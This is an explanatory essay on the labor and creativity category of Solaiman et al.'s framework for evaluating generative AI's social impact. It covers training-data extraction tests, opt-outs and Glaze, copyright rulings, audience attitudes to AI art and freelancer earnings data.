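# Labor and creativity in the Solaiman et al. framework for evaluating generative AI's social impact

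## What the framework is and what it puts under labor and creativity

Developers of generative AI routinely test how well their systems produce text, computer code, images, audio or video. In 2023 there was no official standard for testing how these systems affect the people who use them, compete with them or help build them. In June of that year, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, the machine learning researcher Zeerak Talat and a group of co-authors proposed a step toward one in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). Their framework lists kinds of impact and suggests how to examine each. One of these, "labor and creativity", covers the ownership of creative work and AI's effect on jobs.

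The list came from two workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. In the first, the experts named possible impacts for each modality (the kind of content a system can produce). In the second, they asked which of these impacts anyone could evaluate and how. The authors then opened the draft to a wider group in a session at the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They spent the following year on literature reviews and posted a much-revised version in June 2024. They wrote mainly for people who evaluate AI systems. In the 2023 abstract, they promised a shared repository to which AI researchers could add existing evaluations, but they left it out of the 2024 abstract.

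Solaiman and her co-authors define social impact as the effect of a system on people and communities over any length of time, with a focus on marginalization and on active harm that can be evaluated. Because the definition sets no time limit, it covers effects that build up over years, as changes in employment usually do. It includes only harms for which some method of evaluation exists or could exist, so the list is not meant to be exhaustive.

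### Two halves

The framework divides impacts by where an evaluator can observe them. One half concerns the base system, meaning a model and its components, such as training data, before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. It has seven categories:

- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance (a system working worse for some groups than for others)
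- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- data and content moderation labor

The other half covers impacts on people and society, which appear only once a system is in use. Labor and creativity is one of its five categories. The others are concentration of authority; ecosystem and environment; inequality, marginalization and violence; and trustworthiness and autonomy. Each category has subcategories, and each subcategory includes a description of the impact, a passage on what to evaluate, and recommendations for reducing the harm. The base-system half focuses more on the weaknesses of existing evaluations.

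Labor and creativity has two subcategories. "Intellectual property and ownership" covers rights in the works that developers use as training data and in what the systems produce. Its evaluation passage is mainly about finding out whether a given work was in the training data, for instance through training data extraction, which means getting a model to output examples it has stored. Under "economy and labor market", the central question is whether AI will help workers do their jobs (augmentation) or take over work they used to be paid for (displacement).

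Creative workers have no subcategory of their own. An illustrator appears in the subcategory on intellectual property as the owner of pictures that a developer may have copied, and in the one on the labor market as a worker whose clients may now use an image generator. Evaluating the first requires evidence about the model's training data, while the second requires evidence about demand for illustrators' work. A model may have been trained on an illustrator's pictures even if the illustrator never loses a client, and a model trained entirely on licensed pictures could still reduce the illustrator's work. An evaluator who wants to know the whole effect on one profession has to combine evidence from both subcategories.

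### The labor of building AI

The category leaves out a third group of workers, the crowdworkers and content moderators that generative AI depends on. Crowdworkers are remote workers whom companies pay to do small tasks such as labeling data. Content moderators review harmful material so that a system will not reproduce it. The framework puts both under the base system, as data and content moderation labor, where the questions concern working conditions, health and pay.

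The separation has a practical reason. Workers label a model's training data regardless of how the model is eventually used, and the company that hires them, directly or through a contractor, can find out what they earn. Evaluating their pay therefore requires disclosure from the company. No developer can learn from its own records how its product affects translators' employment, so that evaluation requires labor statistics.

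Crowdwork is also part of the labor market that AI changes, so the boundary is less clean than the list suggests. New labeling jobs count as jobs, and if they are badly paid, a tally of jobs created and lost will make the technology's effect look better than it is. The 2023 version had the separate base-system category but also discussed crowdwork at length under the labor market. The 2024 version moved that discussion out, which is tidier, but a reader who turns only to "labor and creativity" will no longer read about the workers whose jobs generative AI most directly created.

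### From the 2023 version to the handbook

The versions differ on more than crowdwork. The 2023 text on labor and creativity opens with economic incentives to "augment and not automate" human work, which states a preference before describing any measurement. The 2024 text adds experimental evidence on productivity, as well as two policy responses: retraining and an automation tax (a charge on firms that rises with the number of jobs they automate). These additions give evaluators more material to use, and they also move the subcategory closer to economics, where most of the researchers who produce the evidence don't build or test models.

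The author list had grown to 31 by the time of the revision (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2024). The University of Amsterdam's repository lists the revised text as a 56-page chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, dated 28 June 2024. The last preprint version has the same date, so the 2024 text was probably the manuscript for the book. The chapter was published on 18 December 2025 as *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2025). Its catalogue record shows a shorter title and one more author, Apostol Vassilev, who was listed on the 2023 version but not the 2024 one.

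The preprint's listing now carries a notice that Talat withdrew it, next to a date in June 2024. An older copy of the listing shows the versions of 27 and 28 June 2024 without the notice, so the date probably belongs to the last version and the withdrawal came later. Hugging Face's page for *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* repeats the notice, and neither page gives a reason. This is a weak basis for calling the paper retracted, a word that usually implies serious error or misconduct. The authors also continued to promote the work. Two of them, Gohar and Talat (2025), published a summary that February, and the handbook chapter followed ten months later. An arrangement with the publisher would explain the withdrawal, though nobody involved appears to have said so.

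### Can a general list describe particular harms?

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the most direct criticism of the design in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*. They object to general lists of AI's social impacts and cite this framework as an example. They argue that an impact arises when someone uses a system in a particular setting, so any list drawn up in advance is incomplete and its predictions are hard to verify. They also argue that a list organized around a technology directs attention to whatever evaluators can test in the model itself and makes the developer the main actor.

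Berman and colleagues add that some impacts cannot be measured on a common scale. Listing "trust in media and information", "community erasure" and "intellectual property and ownership" side by side encourages developers to trade one against another, as if they were separate and comparable. In their example, a developer who finds that a model performs badly in an Indigenous language can improve it by collecting more data in that language. Some Aboriginal Australian and Māori communities, however, put control over their cultural knowledge, including language data, ahead of wider access to language technology. Closing the performance gap could then override the community's own decision, and Berman and colleagues argue that the community needs to lead such a choice. Finally, they argue that whoever picks the categories has the power to decide which harms count, and that this choice becomes harder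 to change as evaluation becomes standard practice.

In labor and creativity, the benefits and harms of generative AI can fall on different people. An employer may gain productivity while a freelancer loses income, and no evaluation method can settle how large a gain would justify the loss.

Solaiman et al. had already acknowledged some of the limits that critics describe, however. They present their categories as high-level and non-exhaustive. The critics' point about context is also the basis for the framework's two halves. In the 2024 abstract, Solaiman et al. separate what evaluators can examine in a base system "independent of context" from what they can examine only in a societal one, and they place labor and creativity in the second group. They also offer their account of the weaknesses of existing evaluations as a starting point for investment in better ones. The framework does not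 combine its categories into a score, the step that would force the trade-offs Berman and colleagues fear.

It is harder to tell from the framework's text who decides what to measure. Berman and colleagues want governance to come first, with affected communities helping to oversee a system and able to hold its makers to account, using lists and evaluations as inputs. They leave the practical design of this oversight to others. Their position is closer to the framework's than their paper's title suggests, since a writers' union negotiating over AI would still need to know what had happened to its members' pay. But the framework has no rule that gives the union, rather than the developer, the choice of what to measure.

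Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, address the same gap by asking who is qualified. They distinguish domain experts, who have training in a field such as law or data science, from experiential experts, who are living through the situation under study or are close to someone who is. They count nearly 60 people behind the framework, compared with thirty in the original workshops, and classify all of them as domain experts. They praise the group's range but suspect that people with direct experience would have widened some categories or added new ones.

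The evidence comes from rural Togo, where the government used mobile phone records and machine learning to decide who would receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and the re-identification of people in the data, while villagers worried about what would happen if a spouse, other household members or neighbors saw their records. When the researchers first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, many had little to say. Their concerns became clear after the researchers explained the records with pictures and stories and asked how it would feel to have particular people see the records.

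The case shows that specialists can miss a whole class of harm, and that badly chosen questions can hide it even when the right people take part. Because the case concerns privacy, it is not evidence that the framework missed anything about labor, but a similar problem could arise there. An economist can estimate a change in translators' earnings, while a translator is better placed to notice that the job has turned into correcting machine output at a lower rate. Kahn and Kohli leave open how many experts of each kind an evaluation needs and who should settle disagreements between them.

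*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), a related proposal, focuses more on how to evaluate systems than on which categories to include. It argues that machine learning researchers should use measurement theory from the social sciences when they evaluate a system's capabilities, behavior and impacts. This advice suits the labor and creativity category because terms such as "displacement" and "creativity" need an agreed meaning before measurements of them can be useful.

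### Who evaluates, and how often

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, used the framework to measure how much evaluation takes place in public. Solaiman and Talat advised on the study, and several of their co-authors on the framework took part, so it is not an outside test of the categories. The team examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 post-release sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored the detail of the reporting in each category from 0 to 3, with 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

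The study counted only the seven base-system categories. It excluded the people-and-society half because that half depends on how and where people use a system. Labor and creativity therefore has no score, and the only labor the study covers is that of data workers and content moderators.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from how the team collected its material. They found third-party studies by searching for evaluations in each category, so each study was likely to contain one, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every category it left out. The scores also measure disclosure rather than quality, so a company that keeps its evaluation results private gets the same score as one that never evaluated its model.

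Even with those cautions, developers rarely reported on data and content moderation labor. It appeared in 15 of their 186 reports (8.06%). In a sample of 16 developers, 11 averaged zero, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face. Google and Cohere had the highest average, 0.67, which is less than a vague mention per report. The 33 sampled models released between April and September 2025 averaged zero.

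In categories such as bias, outside researchers can test a model themselves, so they make up for much of what developers leave out. They mostly can't do this for labor and creativity. Reuel and colleagues point out that an outsider needs the developer to disclose how many people labeled data, in which countries and for which tasks. The team also interviewed ten representatives of AI developers, and one from a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Evaluating what a labeling contractor pays its staff seldom helps with adoption or directly affects business metrics.

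## Intellectual property: finding out whether a work was used and who has rights in it

Solaiman et al. treat the law on generative AI and creative work as unsettled, both for training on creative works and for outputs that copy them. They give evaluators the narrower question of whether a given work was in the training data. Developers can answer it by disclosing what they used, but many don't, and a list of copyrighted works would help anyone planning to sue them. Without disclosure, outsiders have to rely on technical tests, which differ considerably in what they can prove.

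### Getting a model to reproduce a picture

Training data extraction can recover only what a model has memorized, meaning stored closely enough to reproduce. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried it on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator trained on 160 million images by their count. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Different noise normally produces a different picture, even with the same prompt, so if many runs of one prompt produce nearly the same picture, the model is probably reproducing a memorized image.

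The team picked the 350,000 most-duplicated examples in the training data, because models are far more likely to memorize a picture that is repeated many times. They used the captions as prompts and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged the result as a likely copy. Plain gray backgrounds made some unrelated images score as similar, so the team cut each image into 16 tiles and compared two images by the pair of tiles that differed most.

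To decide whether a flagged image matched a training image, the researchers measured the average difference between the two on a scale from 0 to 1. A portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz differed from its training image by 0.031, and the two look like the same photograph. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the attack produced 94 confirmed copies with a cutoff of 0.15, or 109 when the researchers also judged images by eye. That is fewer than one copy for every 3,000 captions, even though these were the captions most likely to produce copies.

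An illustrator who finds no match with such a test therefore learns very little about whether the developer used their work. A model is unlikely to memorize a drawing posted once on a personal website, even if the developer trained on it. The test also requires inside knowledge, because the person running it needs captions from the training data to use as prompts and the original images to confirm a match.

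### Getting a model to reproduce a book

For text, the usual test is to give a model the beginning of a passage and see whether it continues the passage word for word. Most such research reported an average over a whole dataset, which is of limited use in a copyright case about one book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

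They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), starting a new passage every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 passages. For each one, they supplied the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given all the text before it. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the whole continuation only about 0.5% of the time. The team counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of roughly 87% per token. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted continuation.

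A model could in principle produce the right words by chance, so the team also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data ended before 2025, on four books published in 2025, which it could not have memorized. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every continuation was more than a trillion times less likely than the threshold required, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. When distinctive text does meet the threshold, that is therefore very good evidence that the model learned it somewhere.

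Most models had memorized little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got it to generate a nearly perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book from the first few words. The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled across Books3, so the average doesn't show that it had memorized some books almost entirely.

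The results for two of the books, as the share that the team could extract when they required p to be at least 1%, were:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which includes both novels. Failure to extract a work is therefore not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Someone who had only the Pythia result for *Harry Potter* might well have concluded that Pythia's developer never used the book.

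Extracting a passage from a model shows that the model has learned those words, but not which copy they came from. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. These included passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had almost certainly learned from other pages that quote them. The source matters if the complaint is that a developer used a pirated copy.

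The procedure also requires the book's full text and the model's probability for each token. Companies that sell chatbot access don't usually provide those probabilities, so outsiders can run this version of the test mainly on open models.

### Searching the dataset

If a training dataset is public, an evaluator can search it for the work directly instead of testing the model. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools to count and search the contents of ten large text collections totaling more than 35 terabytes. A novelist can enter a distinctive sentence and find the documents that contain it. A match shows that the sentence is in the collection, whether or not any model has memorized it. The team also found that about half the documents in two of the collections were duplicates, which is relevant to extraction because models are more likely to memorize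 repeated text.

Have I Been Trained, a website from the company Spawning, did something similar for pictures. It searched LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned online images. A German nonprofit compiled the list, and Stability AI drew on it to train Stable Diffusion. An artist could type in a name or upload a picture, and the site returned the closest matches.

Finding a work in LAION-5B does not prove that a developer trained on it. Developers usually train on a filtered part of such a list, and some links are dead by the time they download the pictures, so someone still has to establish that the developer used the part containing the work. Not finding the work is even weaker evidence that it wasn't used, because the developer may have had other sources. LAION withdrew the list in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material,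 and issued a cleaned version the next year. A search of the new version can miss pictures that older models trained on.

Neither tool can search a dataset that a company keeps private, so neither can be used on most of the leading commercial systems.

### Prompting for lookalikes

In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and film concept artist Reid Southen tested the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E 3 using only ordinary user accounts. They entered short prompts and compared the results with film stills and well-known characters. Some prompts named a film, but others didn't, and "animated toys" was enough to produce characters from *Toy Story*. Several Midjourney images were very close to film frames.

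This method works on closed systems, and it shows that a user can receive a picture of somebody else's character without asking for it. But Marcus and Southen chose their prompts and examples, so they could not say how often this happens. A closer lookalike is also stronger evidence of what was in the training data. A near-exact film frame is good evidence that the frame, or a copy of it, was included. A recognizable cartoon character is weaker evidence that any particular picture was included, because the model could have learned the character from posters, merchandise or fan art.

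A failed attempt to prompt a model into reproducing a work is little evidence that the work wasn't used, since another prompt might have succeeded. Prompting also works better for famous works. Most people would recognize a Disney character in an image, but an illustrator with a small following may be the only person who would notice a copy of their work.

### A picture that was used but cannot be extracted

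Suppose an illustrator finds their drawing of a lighthouse in a public dataset, and a developer confirms that it was used to train a model. The illustrator enters the drawing's caption 500 times and gets 500 different lighthouses, none close to the original. These results show no sign that the model memorized the drawing, even though it was trained on it. A different prompt or access to the model's internals might still reveal evidence of memorization.

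Neither finding is enough to determine whether the developer infringed copyright. The developer had to copy the drawing to train on it, and whether that was lawful depends on permission or on an exception such as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without consent. The model's inability to reproduce the drawing may help the developer's case, but the developer still made a copy for training.

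The outputs must be assessed separately, and pixel distance is a poor guide to whether they infringe. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an unmistakable likeness, but they didn't count it as memorized because it was more than 0.3 away from every training image. A court would instead compare the protected expression in two pictures. If one of the 500 lighthouses reproduced the drawing's composition and details in mirror image, it would fail the extraction test but might still infringe. An output can also pass the test and not infringe. The portrait of Lotz was a nearly perfect copy, but its Creative Commons license permits copying and reuse on certain conditions.

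### Opt-outs and Glaze

As remedies, Solaiman et al. suggest letting creators opt in to training or opt out of it, and note that such arrangements "depend on adherence" by developers. An opt-in rule requires the developer to ask first, while an opt-out rule leaves the artist to object, perhaps separately for every site that has reposted a picture.

Spawning ran the best-known early opt-out through Have I Been Trained. Stability AI agreed to respect it for Stable Diffusion 3, and by March 2023 the opt-out covered more than 80 million works, many of them registered in bulk by partner platforms. The agreement was voluntary and came too late for models the company had already released. Artists also can't easily check whether a developer has kept such a promise. If the dataset is private, an artist can only try to extract the work from the model, and a failed attempt doesn't show that the developer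 left the work out.

Artists can use Glaze without the developer's cooperation. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) built it at the University of Chicago to counter people who train an existing image generator further on one artist's pictures so that it imitates that artist, who can lose commissions as a result. The software makes a version of the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then slightly alters the original so that the features an image model extracts from it are as close as possible to those of the restyled version, while a limit on visible change keeps it looking much the same to people. A model that trains on the altered pictures learns the wrong style.

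The team tested Glaze partly by asking more than 1,000 artists to judge the results, and reported that it disrupted imitation over 92% of the time under normal conditions and over 85% of the time when the imitator tried to counter it. This kind of protection has not lasted, because researchers have since found ways to weaken or remove it and artists cannot recall the altered pictures they have already posted.

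At its best, Glaze helps protect an artist's general style, which copyright mostly doesn't cover because it protects particular works. An opt-out is meant to keep a picture out of a dataset, but a picture altered with Glaze can still be included in one. Glaze also doesn't protect pictures that a developer copied before they were altered.

### What the courts have settled

Cooper and colleagues divide the legal dispute into three questions: whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it, and whether a model's outputs are copies. Courts have made the most progress on the first question.

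The lawsuit that Solaiman et al. cite raises all of these issues. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick ruled only that the artists had alleged enough for their main copyright claims to go ahead, including those based on the idea that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work.

Two federal judges in California ruled on fair use in June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he added that training without permission would often be illegal. One of those authors was Richard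 Kadrey. Meta's models had trained on his novel *Sandman Slim* and memorized hardly any of it, but the lack of market evidence decided the case.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Authors could look up their titles in a searchable list and learn more than they could have from any extraction test. But the list showed only that Anthropic had downloaded a book, not that it had trained a model on it. Because the case ended in a settlement, it set no precedent on fair use.

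In September 2026, in the first appeals court ruling on fair use in AI training, the Third Circuit held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a competitor. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether fair use covers training generative models remains open (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November (Authors Alliance, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2026).

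Whether a model can itself be a copy is even less settled. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of song lyrics they had memorized. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. This matters to developers because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which Cooper and colleagues point out could include a model. Their results are also a problem for authors, because it is harder to argue that all authors belong in a single class action if a model has memorized one plaintiff's book and almost none of another's.

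A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author, so a picture made entirely by a machine has no copyright in the United States. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with an AI tool for it to be copyrighted.

European law has done more about disclosure and opt-outs. Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for example in a form that software can read. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those reservations. Since August 2025, developers have also had to publish a summary of the training data for each new model, and they have until August 2027 to do so for older ones. Under the official template, they must name large public datasets and the web domains that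 supplied the most scraped material, generally the top 10%, but they don't have to list individual works. An illustrator may learn from the summary that a developer scraped a large portfolio site, but not whether it copied a particular drawing.

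## Creative workers: lost income, audience attitudes and comparisons with human work

Solaiman et al. cite different sources on the harm to creative workers, audiences' attitudes to AI art and the quality of machine writing. None of these sources includes measurements of creative workers' income, so the main question about displacement needs other research. Even a complete public list of training data would not show whether an illustrator had lost commissions.

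### Two accounts of the harm

Solaiman et al. cite *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (2023), by Harry Jiang, Lauren Brown and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and artists, on reputational damage and economic loss. Jiang and colleagues view art as a human activity that grows out of the maker's culture and experience. They describe image generators as commercial products that companies build from artists' pictures without asking or paying, and that then compete with those artists for work. An illustrator loses income when a client who would have hired them gets a similar picture for almost nothing.

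Image generators can damage artists' reputations because anyone can use them to circulate pictures in an artist's recognizable style that the artist never made. Sarah Andersen, the cartoonist whose lawsuit the framework cites, had already seen trolls rewrite her comics with neo-Nazi messages, and generators make such forgeries easier. Jiang and colleagues also expect some artists to stop sharing work online and some students to give up on the profession.

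Their evidence is mostly artists' own accounts, news reports and legal analysis. This is enough to show that the harms happen and how they come about, but not to show how common they are or to separate the effect of image generators from other causes, such as a bad year for game studios. Solaiman et al. are therefore justified in citing the paper for kinds of harm, but an evaluator can't use it to estimate losses.

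Nantheera Anantrasirichai and David Bull give a milder picture in *Artificial intelligence in the creative industries* (2022), which the framework cites on AI taking over repetitive tasks. They reviewed the technical literature on uses from content creation to post-production and data compression. They expected creative workers to adopt AI widely as a tool, but thought it had achieved only modest success as a creator in its own right and was unlikely to win awards in competition with people.

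The review first appeared online in July 2021, about a year before Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public. In August 2022, a Midjourney picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The review is still a reasonable guide to which tasks software could take over when it appeared, but it has no employment data. Automating repetitive tasks also isn't necessarily good for workers, since a task like removing wires from a film's stunt scenes frame by frame may be a junior artist's whole job.

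### Whether audiences mind

Artists could keep their clients despite cheap competition if buyers wanted human work. *Investigating the negative bias towards artificial intelligence* (Chiarella, Torromino et al., 2022), the framework's source on audience attitudes, tested whether the name of the maker changes how much people like a picture. The participants were 110 visitors to a contemporary art fair in Verona, including 67 artists, scholars, collectors and designers.

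Each visitor stood in front of a covered abstract painting, heard that either a human or an AI had made it, and looked at it for a minute after the experimenter removed the cover. The visitor then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I really like this painting", and repeated these steps with a second painting and the other label. One human artist had painted both with the same method, and they differed mainly in the color of some shapes. The team varied which painting got which label and which label came first.

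Across all visitors, the label made no significant difference. Paintings labelled "human" scored 2.50 on average, and those labelled "AI" about 2.46. The difference was significant only among the 55 visitors who saw the "human" painting first, who gave it 2.50 and the "AI" one 2.20. Those who saw the "AI" painting first gave it 2.71 and the "human" one 2.50, but that difference could be due to chance. Art expertise didn't change the result. Chiarella and colleagues infer that people rate AI work lower when they have human work to compare it with.

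Later writers have made the finding sound stronger. *Humans versus AI* (2023), another study of the same bias, summarizes it as a tendency to prefer the painting with the human label, without mentioning that this depended on the order.

The experiment provides little evidence about demand for human artists. Participants didn't have to pay for anything, and because a person painted both pictures, the ratings don't show how people react to pictures made by AI. The team chose abstract paintings partly because earlier research suggested that the bias would be weaker for them, so portraits or children's book illustrations might produce different results. The paper also appeared in July 2022, before the public argument over image generators had properly begun.

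*Who made the paintings* (2022) comes closer to measuring demand because its participants also rated their willingness to buy. Art experts liked paintings less, and were less willing to buy them, when they believed AI had made them. People without art training showed no such preference. People who say they would buy a painting may not do so, but the difference between the groups suggests that a gallery painter has more protection from AI competition than someone who sells prints to the general public.

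Even where a bias exists, sellers may be able to reduce it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, ran three experiments in which every picture came from AI and only the labels differed. The bias was much smaller when conditions favored quick, automatic reactions than when they made people think about the picture. A short text that helped viewers find meaning in the work also reduced it.

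In all these experiments, researchers tell participants whether a person or an AI made the picture. In much commercial illustration, an art director or marketing manager chooses and pays for the image, and the public never learns how it was made. Viewers' reactions to an AI label then matter only if the buyer expects them to find out.

### Comparing machine and human work

Solaiman et al. suggest that comparing a system's output with human output can signal whether it is likely to replace human workers, and they cite a study of machine storytelling. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) mainly compared two AI models, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older model built specifically for stories. It used human stories from a Reddit forum as a reference.

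The researchers scored the stories with automatic measures. To test whether a model used a story's prompt, for example, they paired a human-written story with its real prompt and with each of nine random ones, then checked whether the model assigned the story the highest probability under the real prompt. GPT-2 succeeded 80.16% of the time and the older model 39.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. They also measured repetition by the share of distinct words in a story.

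The results depended heavily on a setting called k, which limits a model's choice of each next word to the k most probable ones. With k at 10, 42.4% of the words in the older model's stories were distinct, compared with 60.0% in human stories, and GPT-2 was almost as repetitive. When k covered the whole vocabulary, both models came close to the human figures on most measures, but their stories lacked common sense and were incoherent from one sentence to the next.

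A machine can therefore match human writing on these measures while producing nonsense. See and colleagues used no human judges, though they acknowledged that human evaluation was the only reliable way to assess overall quality. Their study is useful for describing generated text, but it gives no evidence that such a comparison predicts what happens to writers' jobs.

Better measures of quality wouldn't by themselves show whether creative workers will lose income. A client may accept worse text because it costs almost nothing, as many businesses do with product descriptions. Another may keep paying a person for work that a machine does equally well, because the client needs someone to discuss revisions with, someone to take responsibility for errors, or a known name on the cover.

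Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a much stronger comparison. They paid 28 writers from leading US master of fine arts (MFA) programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by each author. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on the author's complete works, excluding the original passages that the human writers had to imitate.

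The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The share of choices that went to the AI passage was:

| Readers | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | about 29% | about 27% | 74% | 58% |
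| General readers | about 51% | about 57% | 80% | 70% |

The shares for prompted AI are calculated from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Odds ratios can make preferences look more extreme than they were. For example, the odds ratio of 5.42 for general readers' view of the fine-tuned model's quality corresponds to the 70% in the table.

Expert readers clearly preferred the human writing to the prompted AI passages, but had a modest preference for the AI passages after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the text hard to identify as AI-written. Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning on one author and generating 100,000 words was $81, while the human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the work of turning the raw text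 into a publishable book.

The human writers in the study were imitating other authors' styles on assignment, so the result doesn't show that readers prefer AI writing to Han Kang's own. The fine-tuning part of the study also used only 30 AI-written passages, one per author. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, which suggests that their tastes varied widely.

The study most closely matches the situation of ghostwriters and others who write in a house style. For novelists, it leaves out how readers behave when they know a book is AI-written and see its price. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their blind design can't measure this, and that a low enough price might win readers over even when the AI authorship is fully disclosed.

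### Earnings and job postings

Freelance platforms provide some of the best direct evidence on income because they record jobs and payments. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), followed freelancers on Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared people in exposed fields, such as writing and copyediting, with people in less exposed ones to account for changes that affected the whole platform. The exposed freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. A similar comparison found that freelancers who did image work lost 3.7% of their jobs and 9.4% of their earnings after the leading image generators were released in 2022. A record of high-quality work did not protect freelancers from these losses.

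Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), analyzed more than a million job posts on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to jobs that depend more on manual work. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. Ole Teutloff, Johanna Einsiedler and colleagues, in *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), divided postings into 116 groups of skills and found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, was 20–50% below its expected trend. Demand fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks.

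The 5.2% is the average loss for freelancers in exposed fields, while a fall in postings also reflects clients who stopped advertising, so the two percentages are not interchangeable. Both are stronger evidence of displacement than any comparison of quality because they reflect how clients spent their money. But they cover only the early period after each release, when the systems were far weaker than those of 2026, and freelance platforms specialize in small jobs. A staff illustrator's salary or a novelist's royalties could change quite differently.

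Surveys reach people missing from platform data, but they mix reports of losses with predictions. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. For *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists, of whom 39% said their income had already suffered and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. The 39% figure is self-reported, without payment records or a comparison group, and the 51% figure is a forecast. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 artists and also recorded concern about the art workforce rather than measured losses.

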